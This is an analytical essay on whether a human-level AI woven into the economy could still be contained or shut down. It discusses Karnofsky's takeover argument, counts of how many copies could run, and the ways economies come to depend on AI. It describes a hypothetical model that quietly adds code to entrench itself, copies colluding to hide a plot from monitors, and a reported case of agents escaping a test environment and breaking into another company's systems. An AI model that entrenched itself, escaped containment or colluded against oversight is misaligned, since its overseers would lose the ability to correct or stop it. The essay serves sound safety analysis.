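# Whether a human-level AI integrated into the economy could still be contained or shut down

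## What the claim says and what "impossible to shut down" can mean

Some writers on AI risk argue that people could lose the power to stop an AI no smarter than they are, because the economy would depend on it. Very many copies of the AI would do work that people rely on, and switching them off would cause great damage, so those who could give the order would put it off until the AI had made itself hard to reach. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay is the best-known version of this argument. Many other arguments that people could lose the power to stop an AI assume superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than any person at nearly every kind of thinking. The usual reply to all of these arguments is that computers need electricity and people can cut it.

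Suppose a company trains a model and rents out its services. After some years, the model releases payments for banks, dispatches freight for haulage firms, and writes and repairs software for several thousand other businesses. An auditor then discovers that the model has been adding code nobody asked for, all of which makes it harder to replace. Could the company or a government stop it?

Legislators already have uses of this kind in mind. US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, worked together on an AI Kill Switch Act in the summer of 2026. Shortly before, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into a system at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes a statement in which Lieu said that AI was moving from answering questions to taking actions,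 such as executing financial transactions and controlling transport systems.

### How a company runs a model, and how it stops

Here, a human-level AI means one that can do roughly what a skilled person working remotely at a computer can do, though it will do some tasks better than people and others worse. It is unaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, which need not involve malice or consciousness. For example, training might have given the model in the invented case a tendency to keep itself in use.

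A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it. Running a model is called inference, and it costs much less than training, which produces the weights. To serve customers, the company loads the weights into the memory of chips in one or more data centres. When a request arrives over the network, the chips compute a response, and software acts on it, for example by releasing a payment or booking a lorry. Each running instance is a copy, and many copies can run from the same weights at once.

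Little changes physically when the company stops serving the model. Engineers set the system that routes requests to reject them, and they end the running processes. The chips sit idle until somebody loads another model onto them. The weights stay in storage, so the company can bring the model back the same day. The disruption falls on customers such as the haulage firm, whose software sends a request and gets an error. Stopping the model doesn't undo what its copies did earlier. Code they wrote keeps running, and a password they obtained still works until somebody changes it.

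The company's action also affects only the machines it controls. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a given AI are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, 2026). In one scenario from that report, published by the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University, a developer licenses its weights to a mid-sized firm, which adapts the model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented space in a data centre. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no way to switch off the resulting agent. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the developer may not even know who is running it.

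Shutdown means stopping every copy of a given AI, or as many as it takes to end the danger. Containment is milder and means limiting what a running AI can reach or do. In public debate, "kill switch" covers both. Giella's definition, for example, includes an emergency shutdown under human control and a permission control that revokes an AI's access to the internet. The difference matters for the company in the invented case. It could remove the model's permission to change software but let it keep dispatching freight, which would address much of what the auditor found with far less disruption than a shutdown.

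### The argument in five premises

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), a paper on international law, argues that states have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. It bases this duty on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against grave harm. The paper also gives several reasons why people might not be able to just unplug a dangerous AI. The AI might resist because it cannot reach its objective once it is off. It might spread copies of itself across the internet, leaving no central switch. It might hide what it is until it is too late. And if it has become part of power grids, communication networks and the global financial system, shutting it down might bring "civilizational-disrupting costs".

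Their paper describes resistance, duplication and concealment as things a superintelligence would do. Their point about infrastructure carries over most directly to human-level AI because it doesn't assume superintelligence. A mediocre AI that runs the payment system is as hard to remove as a brilliant one. They develop this point least, giving it a single sentence in their discussion of unplugging, without estimating the cost or explaining how the world would have got into that position. They also concede that people may turn out to be able to disable even a runaway superintelligence, but argue that nobody can guarantee it.

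Integration is the spread of an AI through the firms, public services and infrastructure that produce what people need. Dependence means that nobody can carry out a function acceptably without the AI because the alternatives are gone. A haulage firm that uses the AI but keeps its dispatchers has integrated it. Once the dispatchers have left and nobody remembers how the old routing software worked, the firm depends on the AI. It no longer has a fallback, meaning people, older software or another supplier's model that can take over when the AI stops.

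With those terms, the argument runs as follows.

1. Very many copies of a human-level AI will run at once.
2. Essential work will come to depend on them.
3. Stopping them will then be very costly.
4. Those able to order a stop will therefore delay or refuse.
5. The AI will use the delay to put itself out of reach.

Premises 1 to 4 do not depend on the AI's goals. They could all be true of a perfectly obedient system, and versions of them are true of electricity. Premise 5 introduces the AI's goals, and the conclusion depends heavily on it, because a delay in shutting the AI down is disastrous only if the AI gains something from the delay. If premises 1 to 4 hold but premise 5 does not, the company is running a model it distrusts but cannot yet do without. That is unpleasant, but the company can spend the next year rehiring dispatchers and testing a rival's model, then stop its own.

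If it does, the first result is a loss of control. Colgan and colleagues use the definition from the research organisation RAND, which describes loss of control as situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The worst such consequence is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over the human future against people's wishes. The five premises are meant to lead from an ordinary commercial success to a takeover, without anyone doing something that seemed mad at the time.

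People come to depend on the AI while everyone believes it is safe, and learn of the danger only afterwards. A commenter on the essay *Un-unpluggability* thought this was a likelier path to takeover than an AI deliberately making people dependent on it. In the commenter's account, people first rely on narrower systems until shutting them down is unthinkable, even if everyone would say that the systems carried a 1% chance of being used towards human extinction. A more general AI then emerges among those systems and inherits their position.

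The officials had asked whether people could just unplug AI if it got too dangerous. In response, *Un-unpluggability* lists six properties that make any system hard to switch off. A system may gain power too fast for anyone to react, or too quietly for anyone to notice. It may have no single point of failure. Other valuable things may depend on it, as they do on a bank that is too big to fail. It may be able to defend itself, and it may replicate. According to the essay, enough of any one of these properties can make a system hard to switch off. The five-premise argument, by contrast, needs all of its premises, so refuting one defeats the argument. But refuting it doesn't show that the AI would be easy to stop. For example, an AI that could copy itself onto hidden machines within an hour of deployment would be very hard to shut down even if the economy did not depend on it at all.

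### Four meanings of "impossible"

Druzin and colleagues write that shutting down an AI in critical infrastructure "may not be possible without" enormous costs. This claim is about the consequences of a shutdown, not whether one can be carried out, and people in this debate often confuse the two. People use "impossible to shut down" to describe at least four different situations.

- No means exists. Whatever people do, and however long they take over it, some copies keep running. The invented case would come to this if the model had put its weights on machines that nobody could find.
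- A means exists but is too slow. People could track down and stop every copy, but the AI moves elsewhere or does its damage before they finish.
- Stopping would work but costs too much. The company can end every copy this afternoon. By the evening banks cannot pay wages and food is sitting in depots, and the harm from that exceeds the harm the AI threatens.
- Stopping would be worth the cost, but nobody orders it. The directors expect the company to go bankrupt, ministers expect the blame for empty shelves, and each waits for the other to act.

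The last two look the same from outside, since in both the AI keeps running while people who could stop it do nothing. They differ in whether those people are right. If a shutdown would do too much harm, a wise and well-informed government would also leave the AI running, and the remedy is to reduce that harm by maintaining fallbacks. If a shutdown would be worth the harm but nobody will accept it, the problem is who decides and what they personally stand to lose. A better off-switch would not help in either situation, though it would help a good deal if the problem were speed.

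*Un-unpluggability* raises the related question of who "we" are in "can't we just unplug it?" A shutdown would damage things that people value, whether as a livelihood or only as a comfort, and those people have a reason to oppose it. The haulage firms in the invented case, for example, would quickly lobby their representatives against a shutdown. The essay predicts that the earliest pressure against unplugging will come from people with such reasons, and perhaps as much from emotional attachment to AI systems as from economic need.

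Several well-known statements address only one of the four situations. Giella reports that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, dismissed talk of kill switches because no AI so far seizes machines by itself and defeats attempts to switch it off. This is a claim that a means of shutdown exists for now, not that the harm from using it would be acceptable. SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered both issues. It would have required developers to build in the ability to carry out a full shutdown promptly, and to take into account the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, a clause that Druzin and colleagues quote in a footnote.

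Colgan and colleagues are mostly concerned with speed. They find that if the United States concluded tomorrow that an AI had escaped its operator and that somebody had to cut its power, neither federal nor state officials could legally do so quickly. Data centres also have on-site backup power, which kept them running in two recent events after they lost their connection to the grid. They set aside the hardest kind of AI, one that can re-establish itself on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They think cutting the power is unlikely to work against that kind.

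The meaning of "impossible" changes over the five premises. Premise 3 concerns the cost of a shutdown, premise 4 concerns reluctance to carry it out, and only premise 5 concerns a lack of means to do so. The claim that a shutdown would be impossible on the first day after the auditor's discovery is therefore much weaker than the claim that it would be impossible in the following year.

### One copy, one model, one company, all AI

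Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, stated the opposite view most plainly, telling Hall in the September 2026 article *What even is an AI kill switch?* that "you literally unplug a cable". Where a company controls the servers, cutting their power or network connection may be enough, and Vermeer called a local cut-off switch "probably technically trivial". But Vermeer also called a global shutdown almost impossible, and added that even where a kill switch is easy to build, the incentives run against using it because a shutdown disrupts operations and harms competitiveness. These answers are consistent because they concern different amounts of AI and different obstacles.

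How much AI somebody proposes to stop makes as much difference as what "impossible" means. In the invented case the options look like this:

| What stops | Who could do it | What could take over the work |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | The company, or the customer using it | Another copy of the same model |
| One model | The company, and anyone else who holds the weights | The company's previous model, or a rival's |
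| One company's models | The company, or a government that compels it | Rivals' models, if the rivals have chips to spare |
| All AI | No single actor: it takes every developer, cloud provider and owner of suitable chips | People and older software, where any remain |

Ending one copy is easy, and companies do it routinely as tasks finish. But it doesn't fix the fault the auditor found, because the next copy runs from the same weights and has the same tendencies. Withdrawing the model is nearly as easy on the company's own servers. The disruption might also be modest, perhaps a week of poor service for customers, if last year's model can still release payments and book lorries. But if the company has licensed the weights to others, copies will keep running elsewhere after it has stopped all of its own.

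Shutting down all AI would be harder than shutting down a single model, because open-weight models are stored on hardware that belongs to a great many people in many countries. There is almost no means of stopping them all. The disruption would also be far greater, since no other AI could take over the work. The claim that "AI cannot be shut down" is therefore most plausible when it refers to all AI, but it is easy to apply it to a single unaligned model, where it may well be false. It is just as easy to overestimate what a company proves by shutting down one data centre, which shows only that it can stop the copies running there.

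The company's choice among these stops depends on how far the fault extends, and the auditor has examined only one model. If the company trained last year's model by the same methods, that model may have the same fault, and the company would have to fall back on a rival's model instead. If the rival uses similar methods, its models may have the fault too. The company could face this choice within hours of the discovery, before anyone has had time to check the other models, and each wider stop leaves it fewer ways to keep the payments and the lorries moving.

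## How many human-level AIs could run at once, and whether they would act together

Karnofsky's 2022 essay deliberately avoids relying on superintelligence. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, accepts that an AI far smarter than people might design unprecedented weapons or talk anybody into anything. But he argues that AI would pose a danger even without such powers, because a company can copy a trained AI, but not a trained engineer. There would be a great many AIs, each about as capable as the most capable people. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he says he believes the whole case for concern holds "assuming that AI will never be smarter than a human".

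Karnofsky's essay compares human-level AIs to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation over the internet. The comparison depends on there being many AIs with a common purpose. Karnofsky calculates how many there could be, but he assumes the common purpose. He considers what would happen if AIs joined forces against people, and leaves for later the question of whether they would.

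### 300 million years of work

The calculation has two inputs, both based on a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra that uses the human brain to estimate how much computing a human-level AI would need. Training the AI takes 10^30 operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. Running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. Suppose that the developer, once training ends, uses the same amount of computing to run copies:

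10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds

A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies running for a year each. That many copies would equal 6% of the world's roughly 5 billion people of working age. A copy that never stops works 168 hours a week, a little over four times a 40-hour week, so the copies would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion full-time workers. Karnofsky treats this as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more chips and look for ways to run more copies on each chip.

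The result depends almost entirely on how much more computing it takes to train the AI than to run it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the AI takes the same computing to run, a training run of that size gives 160,000 years of running time instead of 300 million. Karnofsky's population would require a training run 2,000 times larger than Grok 4's. Training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace they would grow 2,000-fold in a little under five years.

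The estimate of the computation needed to run each copy looks more accurate. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) examines the computation needed to serve Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model. Models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces of words, and Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its weights for each token, at two operations per weight. A copy that writes 35 tokens a second, and reads 25 for every one it writes, therefore needs about 6 × 10^13 operations per second. This figure leaves out some of the computation, as well as the savings from storing text that the model has already read, but it is surprisingly close to one that Karnofsky took from estimates about brains.

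### Whether the chips would be free

A reader of the essay asked whether a developer that rented its chips and spent 99% of its budget on training would have any money left to run copies. Karnofsky replied that investors who had paid for a speculative training run would pay at least as much again once it had produced a human-level AI, and that computing would soon get cheaper. Spending since then fits this reply. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

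The chips might also be busy. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while rough proxies for demand were growing about tenfold, and Anthropic had already cut its customers' allowances at peak hours. A shortage of chips limits how many copies can run, but it also means that few chips stand idle. A developer with a new human-level AI would therefore have to take chips from customers of its older models or from the training of its next one. It would probably take them from the customers, because the new AI's work would be worth more.

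Karnofsky's count should be lower for two technical reasons. It divides one number of operations by another, which assumes that chips spend all their time calculating, but in Epoch AI's model they mostly wait for data from memory while generating text. The chips also fell short of their rated speeds when Epoch AI calibrated the model against real tests, reaching about 65% for calculation and only 30% for memory.

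Current models also write out long passages of reasoning before they act, and each token of it takes up chip time. A copy that spends nine-tenths of its tokens on reasoning finishes its work ten times more slowly than its writing speed suggests, so a count of copies can overstate how much work they do. The count can also understate it, because 35 tokens a second is more than 20 words a second, far faster than any person writes.

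### The sum with 2026 figures

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) count each continuously running session, or copy, of a model as one agent. The hardware tester Artificial Analysis uses a similar unit. Its *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that measures how many coding sessions a system can serve at once without becoming too slow. The test replays recorded sessions of up to 200 turns, in which the model reads an average of about 27,000 tokens per request.

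Two estimates of how many copies fit on one chip roughly agree. Epoch AI estimates that the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together write 6 billion tokens a second if the model read 25,000 tokens per request. At 35 tokens a second each, that is about 170 million copies, or 50 per chip. NVIDIA reports 57.5 copies per GB300 chip in Artificial Analysis's test, which used a different open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two figures are less comparable than they appear, because NVIDIA gives the test's slowest permitted speed as 30 tokens a second, while Artificial Analysis gives it as 20.

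Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) compared that growth with the growth in raw computing power, which was only 2.6-fold. The table starts from the 170 million copies and adds one assumption in each row.

| Assumption added | Copies at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capacity grew 4.6-fold during 2026 | 790 million |
| Every copy is of a top model, which takes 11 to 57 times as much hardware | 14 to 69 million |
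| One-fifth of the chips run such copies | 3 to 14 million |
| One company has 11% of the chips | 300,000 to 1.5 million |

Li's growth figure covers the year to mid-2026, and the table assumes that the pace held until December. Li and Bye estimate that the same hardware could supply the working hours of 8 billion people with DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 140 to 700 million with the most capable models, and the range of 11 to 57 is the ratio between those estimates. One-fifth is their conservative guess at the share of computing that serves paying customers; the true share may be much higher. The 11% is roughly OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on an older Nvidia chip, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*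 puts the world total in January 2026 at just over 15 million.

The table understates the total by leaving out every other type of chip, but it also assumes that owners have installed and powered everything they bought, which inflates its figures. The figures would be lower for work that requires the model to process much more text at once. Epoch AI's estimate of capacity falls twelvefold at 128,000 tokens per request.

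A single company's best model might have about a million copies running at the end of 2026. That is a few hundred times fewer than Karnofsky's figure, but in hours worked it still equals between 1 and 6 million full-time workers. If the company gave the model all of its chips, there would be five times as many copies.

Three more years of 4.6-fold annual growth would multiply every figure in the table by about 100, roughly reaching Karnofsky's scale. But much of the recent growth came from better chips, and *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, a hundredfold increase would take five years. Better software might shorten that considerably, since Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold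 and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

Li and Bye base their own forecast on shipments from 2025 through 2027 of high-speed memory, the part that limits chip production. They conclude that chips made in those years could run tens to hundreds of millions of copies of today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, presents the 1.9 billion figure as an upper bound. Limited electricity might well keep the number below that. At NVIDIA's figure of 61,400 copies per megawatt, 1.9 billion copies would need about 31 gigawatts for the chips alone, without cooling or networking. In January 2026, all the world's AI chips together needed a little over 10 gigawatts.

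Demand might limit the number of AIs in use more than the supply of chips does. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of that hardware served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. But leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold a year. Li and Bye leave open whether demand will catch up or the world will have a glut of agents. Only copies that do work people rely on matter to the argument about shutdown, so if there were a glut, the hardware figures would overstate the relevant number.

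The essay *Counting AGIs* compares adding 100 million AIs as productive as typical American workers to nearly doubling the US workforce. Based on the figures above, the hardware to run that many copies of a top model could exist within a few years, though it would be spread across several companies.

### A workforce with uneven skills

These sums count each copy as able to do any desk job, but the models of December 2026 are better at some kinds of work than others. They have proved famous theorems, and a quarter of the mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged help from AI, up from 4% in April. For work in general, Li and Bye say only that agents can be much faster than people but vary in the quality of their work.

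This weakens the first premise in one respect. People have different weaknesses, so in a large workforce somebody can usually do what a colleague can't. A million copies of one model all have the same weaknesses, and adding another million doesn't help. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is similarly sceptical that running many agents in parallel makes AI dramatically more capable. If the model in the invented haulage case books lorries perfectly but copes badly whenever a driver is stuck at a border, the firm has to keep some dispatchers, who give it a partial fallback.

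To become hard to stop, an AI only needs to be good at the work that firms hand over and at whatever would help it stay running. Programming helps with both, and models are strong at it. An AI that writes the code for payment systems could be very hard to remove from them even if it were hopeless at negotiating with customs officers. Uneven ability also makes "human-level" a poor threshold for taking precautions. A government that waited for a model to match people at everything might not act until years after the model had surpassed them at programming.

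Models' uneven abilities are therefore a reason not to equate a million copies with a million employees. They probably also delay dependence on AI in jobs that mix easy and hard steps, but they are much less reassuring about jobs made up mostly of tasks models already do well.

### Whether rival AIs would check one another

Even a vast number of AIs might pose no common threat, because different companies and governments would own them. If one company's AI turned against people, the others could help stop it, much as rival states keep each other from conquering the world. Karnofsky considers this "balance of power" objection reasonable against many frightening stories about new weapons. But he argues that it fails if AIs in general have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate to achieve them. The outcome would then depend on how AIs as a whole compare with people as a whole,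 regardless of who owns which AIs.

The reply is sound if the AIs would form one side, but most of the disagreement is about whether they would, and someone who believes in a balance of power doubts it. When a reader pressed the point, Karnofsky conceded that it was unclear whether AIs would share many goals or find each other easier to work with than people, but thought each was at least reasonably likely if developers used very similar methods to make them all.

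Copies of a single model are the most likely to act together because they have the same tendencies. A copy could predict what another would do from what it would do itself, without exchanging messages that someone might intercept. Companies also train copies to work in teams because customers want that. OpenAI's agents worked together in the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

Even so, copies with the same tendencies don't always have the same goal. Suppose one copy in the invented case dispatches freight for a haulage firm and another does so for its main competitor. If training has given the model a tendency to keep the model in use, the two copies want the same outcome. If it has given the model a tendency to get good ratings for its own work, each copy wants the ratings for itself and might report the other for cheating. Whether the copies share a goal depends on whether that goal refers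 to the world or to the particular copy that has it, and we can't infer which from the fact that their weights are identical.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because a plot fails if one member reports it. With 1,000 unrelated AIs, each with an independent 1% chance of reporting, the chance that all of them keep quiet is about 1 in 23,000. Copies of one model are not independent, though. Nearly all of them may keep quiet if the model is disposed to, while copies of a model disposed to report would expose the plot early. A company that uses copies of a model to monitor other copies is relying on the model being disposed to report, and it would do better to use a different developer's model as well.

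Cooperation between different companies' models is harder to predict. Developers train on much the same text with similar methods. Some alignment researchers also expect later developers to copy the first design that works, and therefore expect the first generation of human-level AIs to be either all trustworthy or all untrustworthy. But each company then trains its model further for its own purposes. A reader of Karnofsky's essay pointed out that even a slight difference in goals might ruin cooperation between AIs that pursued those goals single-mindedly. The AIs would also have to trust each other's promises about dividing whatever they gained. At least early on, they might prefer to cooperate with people, because people own the chips and the power stations.

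Rivalry between AIs would not necessarily keep people in charge. The same reader compared it to human wars, which sometimes benefit certain animals but leave humans with nearly all the power to shape the world. More hopefully, AIs competing at an early stage might expose or obstruct one another, giving people time to act.

Karnofsky expects warning signs of an AI takeover but doubts they would be enough, because in revolutions people go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. A reader replied that a civil war divides people with competing interests, whereas an AI takeover would be bad for almost everyone and so give people a strong reason to unite against it. The reader then partly withdrew the point because of humanity's poor record on global problems.

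The argument about shutdown assumes less cooperation among AIs than Karnofsky's story of AIs defeating humanity. For the invented company to lose control of its model, only that model's copies would have to act together, and rival models could stay entirely loyal to people.

### A world with governments in it

Karnofsky's essay says little about who would own the first human-level AI or what other countries would be doing at the time. One critic tried to turn the essay into a scenario set in 2036, the year in Karnofsky's example, and concluded that its largest omission was geopolitics. The critic calculated that 10^30 operations would cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's annual output, and therefore expected governments to direct and pay for the work, most likely with the United States and China in a race.

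Karnofsky imagines the copies doing scientific research and making money, but a government that expected its lead to last between six months and two years would be tempted to use them to secure a lasting advantage through weapons, surveillance, control of mines and territory, or a still better AI. The critic also doubted that anyone could put hundreds of millions of new workers to good use within a year. A manager who received a million analysts overnight would have to invent jobs for them and a hierarchy to run them, which would be much harder than managing a million drones watching a city. New products would also still have to go through trials and regulators.

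The critic still found a takeover plausible, and thought it didn't depend on there being hundreds of millions of copies. Karnofsky has to explain in his essay how AIs would get a place where they were safe from shutdown, but in the critic's account geopolitics would provide one. Governments that feared sabotage or missile strikes would build fortified research sites with their own power supply, comparable to nuclear laboratories or the closed cities of the Soviet Union. The AIs wouldn't need to persuade anyone to build these sites, because people would want them for protection against other people.

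Companies have led AI development so far. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. A race between two equal blocs is therefore a poor description of 2026, though governments could become more involved well before 2036.

National rivalry would partly support the balance-of-power objection, because generals on each side would try hard to keep their AIs from communicating with the enemy's. It would also make a joint shutdown harder to arrange, since neither government would want to switch off its AIs first. The critic expected the country in second place to take less care over its AI's goals than the leader had, because care takes time and that country would already be behind.

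## How an economy comes to depend on AI

The argument's second premise is that copies of a model will do essential work, and that people will lose the ability to do it without them. If nobody would miss their work, a million copies would be easy to switch off. Writers predicted a similar dependence on machines long before anyone had built an electronic computer.

### Two older versions of the argument

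*Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper by the English writer Samuel Butler, argued that machines evolve through their usefulness to people, much as animals evolve through natural selection. Butler wrote that more people spent their lives tending machines every day, and that it was only a question of time before the machines held the real power. He proposed destroying every machine at once, though he can hardly have been serious. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he took the objection as proof that "the mischief is already done".

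Butler returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that revolted against machines and destroyed all those invented in the previous 271 years. The treatise that persuaded its people warns that humans would die out within six weeks if they lost all their tools, clothes and knowledge of mechanics together. The Erewhonians escape this because they can fall back on the older machines, which they kept and still know how to live with.

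The last step of Butler's letter is hasty, because people can be unable to live without machines in general and still fully control each one. In 1863, scrapping every steam engine in Britain would have caused hunger, but an owner who distrusted one boiler could replace it. Butler also noticed that machines depended on people to build, fuel and repair them. Likewise, an AI that needs people to run power stations and chip factories has a reason to keep them working, but this need doesn't give it a reason to obey them.

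Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician whose bombs killed three people, wrote a later version that is closer to the argument about AI. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil before learning who had written it. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) calls Kaczynski's actions murderous but admits to seeing "some merit in the reasoning".

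Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. In this scenario, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until the decisions that keep society running are too complex for people to make. Turning the machines off would then "amount to suicide". He doesn't expect people to hand over power on purpose, or machines to seize it.

Human-level AI could lead to the same dependence without being better than people at everything. A dispatcher as clever as the AI would still be unable to take over from it if she had retired four years ago and the firm had since changed all its routes. Joy took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, who said that the merging of people with robots that Kurzweil predicted would come gradually and that we would get used to it. This is no reassurance against Kaczynski's argument, because he also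 expected people to get used to each step.

### From first use to reliance in one haulage firm

Neither Butler nor Kaczynski explains in any detail how an ordinary business would come to depend on AI. Suppose a haulage firm runs 300 lorries and employs 20 dispatchers, who decide each evening which lorry takes which load.

At first an AI drafts the haulage firm's plan for the next day and the dispatchers correct it. The firm tries this because it is cheap, and low cost has driven real adoption too. In July 2026 Andy Fang, a co-founder of the delivery company DoorDash, wrote that its AI code reviewer sends easier work to Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. In DoorDash's own tests, this pair cost less and performed better than the two Anthropic models the company was then using, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection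 into a governance test*. Saving money doesn't make the haulage firm dependent on the AI, because if the AI stopped tomorrow, the dispatchers would plan the routes as they did last year, at the old cost.

Competition makes going back much harder. Rival hauliers use AI too, cut their staff and lower their prices, and the firm can match them only by letting 15 of its 20 dispatchers go. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions will fall behind those that allow it. Replacing human managers then comes to seem inevitable, although nobody set out to give up authority. A haulier that keeps spare dispatchers pays every week for a safeguard it may need once in ten years, so even a manager who understands the danger may cut them. A rule requiring every haulier to keep some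 would remove the disadvantage, much as safety rules stop airlines from undercutting each other by skimping on maintenance.

The five remaining dispatchers now approve plans instead of making them, and they are probably getting worse at making them. The best-known evidence for this kind of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found such growths in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

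The study can't prove that the AI caused the fall, because the researchers did not randomise patients between the two periods and something else, such as workload, may have changed. If the AI was the cause, the speed is worrying, because these were experienced doctors who still did many examinations unaided, and the fall showed up within months. But doctors who still find four-fifths of what they used to find are a usable fallback. The larger loss may come later, when experienced doctors retire and their successors have never done the work without AI.

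The firm also loses the dispatchers' tools. Somebody cancels the licence for the old routing software because nobody has used it for a year, and nobody updates the records of which depots have a low bridge or ban lorries at night. This can happen without any manager deciding to abandon the fallback. If the firm later rehires its dispatchers, the software won't run and the records will be wrong.

Other businesses adapt to the haulage firm's AI. Warehouses stop fixing loading times in advance because the AI sends them arrival times accurate to five minutes. Supermarkets keep less stock because deliveries have become more reliable. These changes make a return to manual dispatch harder, but the firm has no reason to count them when it decides how many dispatchers to keep. The supermarkets now depend on an AI that they may not know exists, and they have no contract with its developer.

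Finally, the AI may do more work than people could take back. Airbnb, the short-term rental platform, gives some idea of how much work one company can hand to AI. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that a customised version of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with Airbnb's guests and hosts, and that another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. If a person needed five minutes for each exchange, case or call, the work would take about 3,400 people working eight-hour days.

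Airbnb could hire many of those people in time, or more likely manage without most of the summaries. The haulage firm has a harder problem if the AI replans all 300 routes every few minutes. Extra dispatchers couldn't restore that service, because each change affects other dispatchers' lorries and they couldn't consult one another quickly enough. The firm could go back to fixed daily routes, a slower service that worked well enough when supermarkets kept several days' stock. Supermarkets now keep less, so they would run short while everyone adjusted.

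### "Irreversible entanglement" and a test for it

Hendrycks and his co-authors use the term "irreversible entanglement" for the point at which an economy can no longer safely remove AI. In their account, control passes to AI through a series of decisions that each seem sensible, without a coup. People first give AI emails and administrative tasks, then let it supervise departments and run supply chains too large for any person to manage. Each gain in efficiency increases the reliance. Eventually, removing AI from essential infrastructure and markets would risk collapse, and people no longer have the skills to take charge again. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare AI to the power grid, which people can't shut off without immense harm. They expect the same of armed forces, since a country that removed AI from its military would be vulnerable to those that hadn't.

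The passage describes the mechanisms well but gives no evidence of how far they have gone or how long they would take. The argument also doesn't support the word "irreversible". People become less willing to shut AI down as doing so becomes more disruptive, but that doesn't show they would be unable to reverse their dependence over several years. The comparison with the grid doesn't show this either. Societies depend on electricity about as completely as on anything, and that dependence is tolerable partly because people have prepared for the grid to fail. Hospitals keep generators, operators cut off one district to save the rest, and engineers practise restarting a dead grid.

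*Superintelligence Strategy* shows how strong the competitive pressure to adopt AI is. The paper describes the danger of growing reliance on AI, but it also says that successful adoption will be a determining factor in national strength, and that careful integration of AI into military command is increasingly essential. This advice to governments may be right, but a government that followed it would still be moving towards that danger, though more carefully than its rivals.

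*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) asks "whether delegation remains reversible in practice", since a nominal right to withdraw it may be worth little. An organisation can have the legal authority to stop an AI and physical access to the machines, yet find it hard to act because it has no workable alternative. Sienicki and Sienicki don't think this is inevitable, because independent fallbacks, people who keep their expertise and rehearsed procedures for changing over can all make stopping easier.

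Sienicki and Sienicki model people's capacity to intervene as a function of six factors. Four are people's ability to locate the harmful process, observe what it does, find someone with the authority to act, and isolate the parts that need to stop. The other two are how much important work depends on the AI and how much independent fallback capacity exists. They give no formula for combining the factors and no units for measuring them, so nobody could use the function to score a real company.

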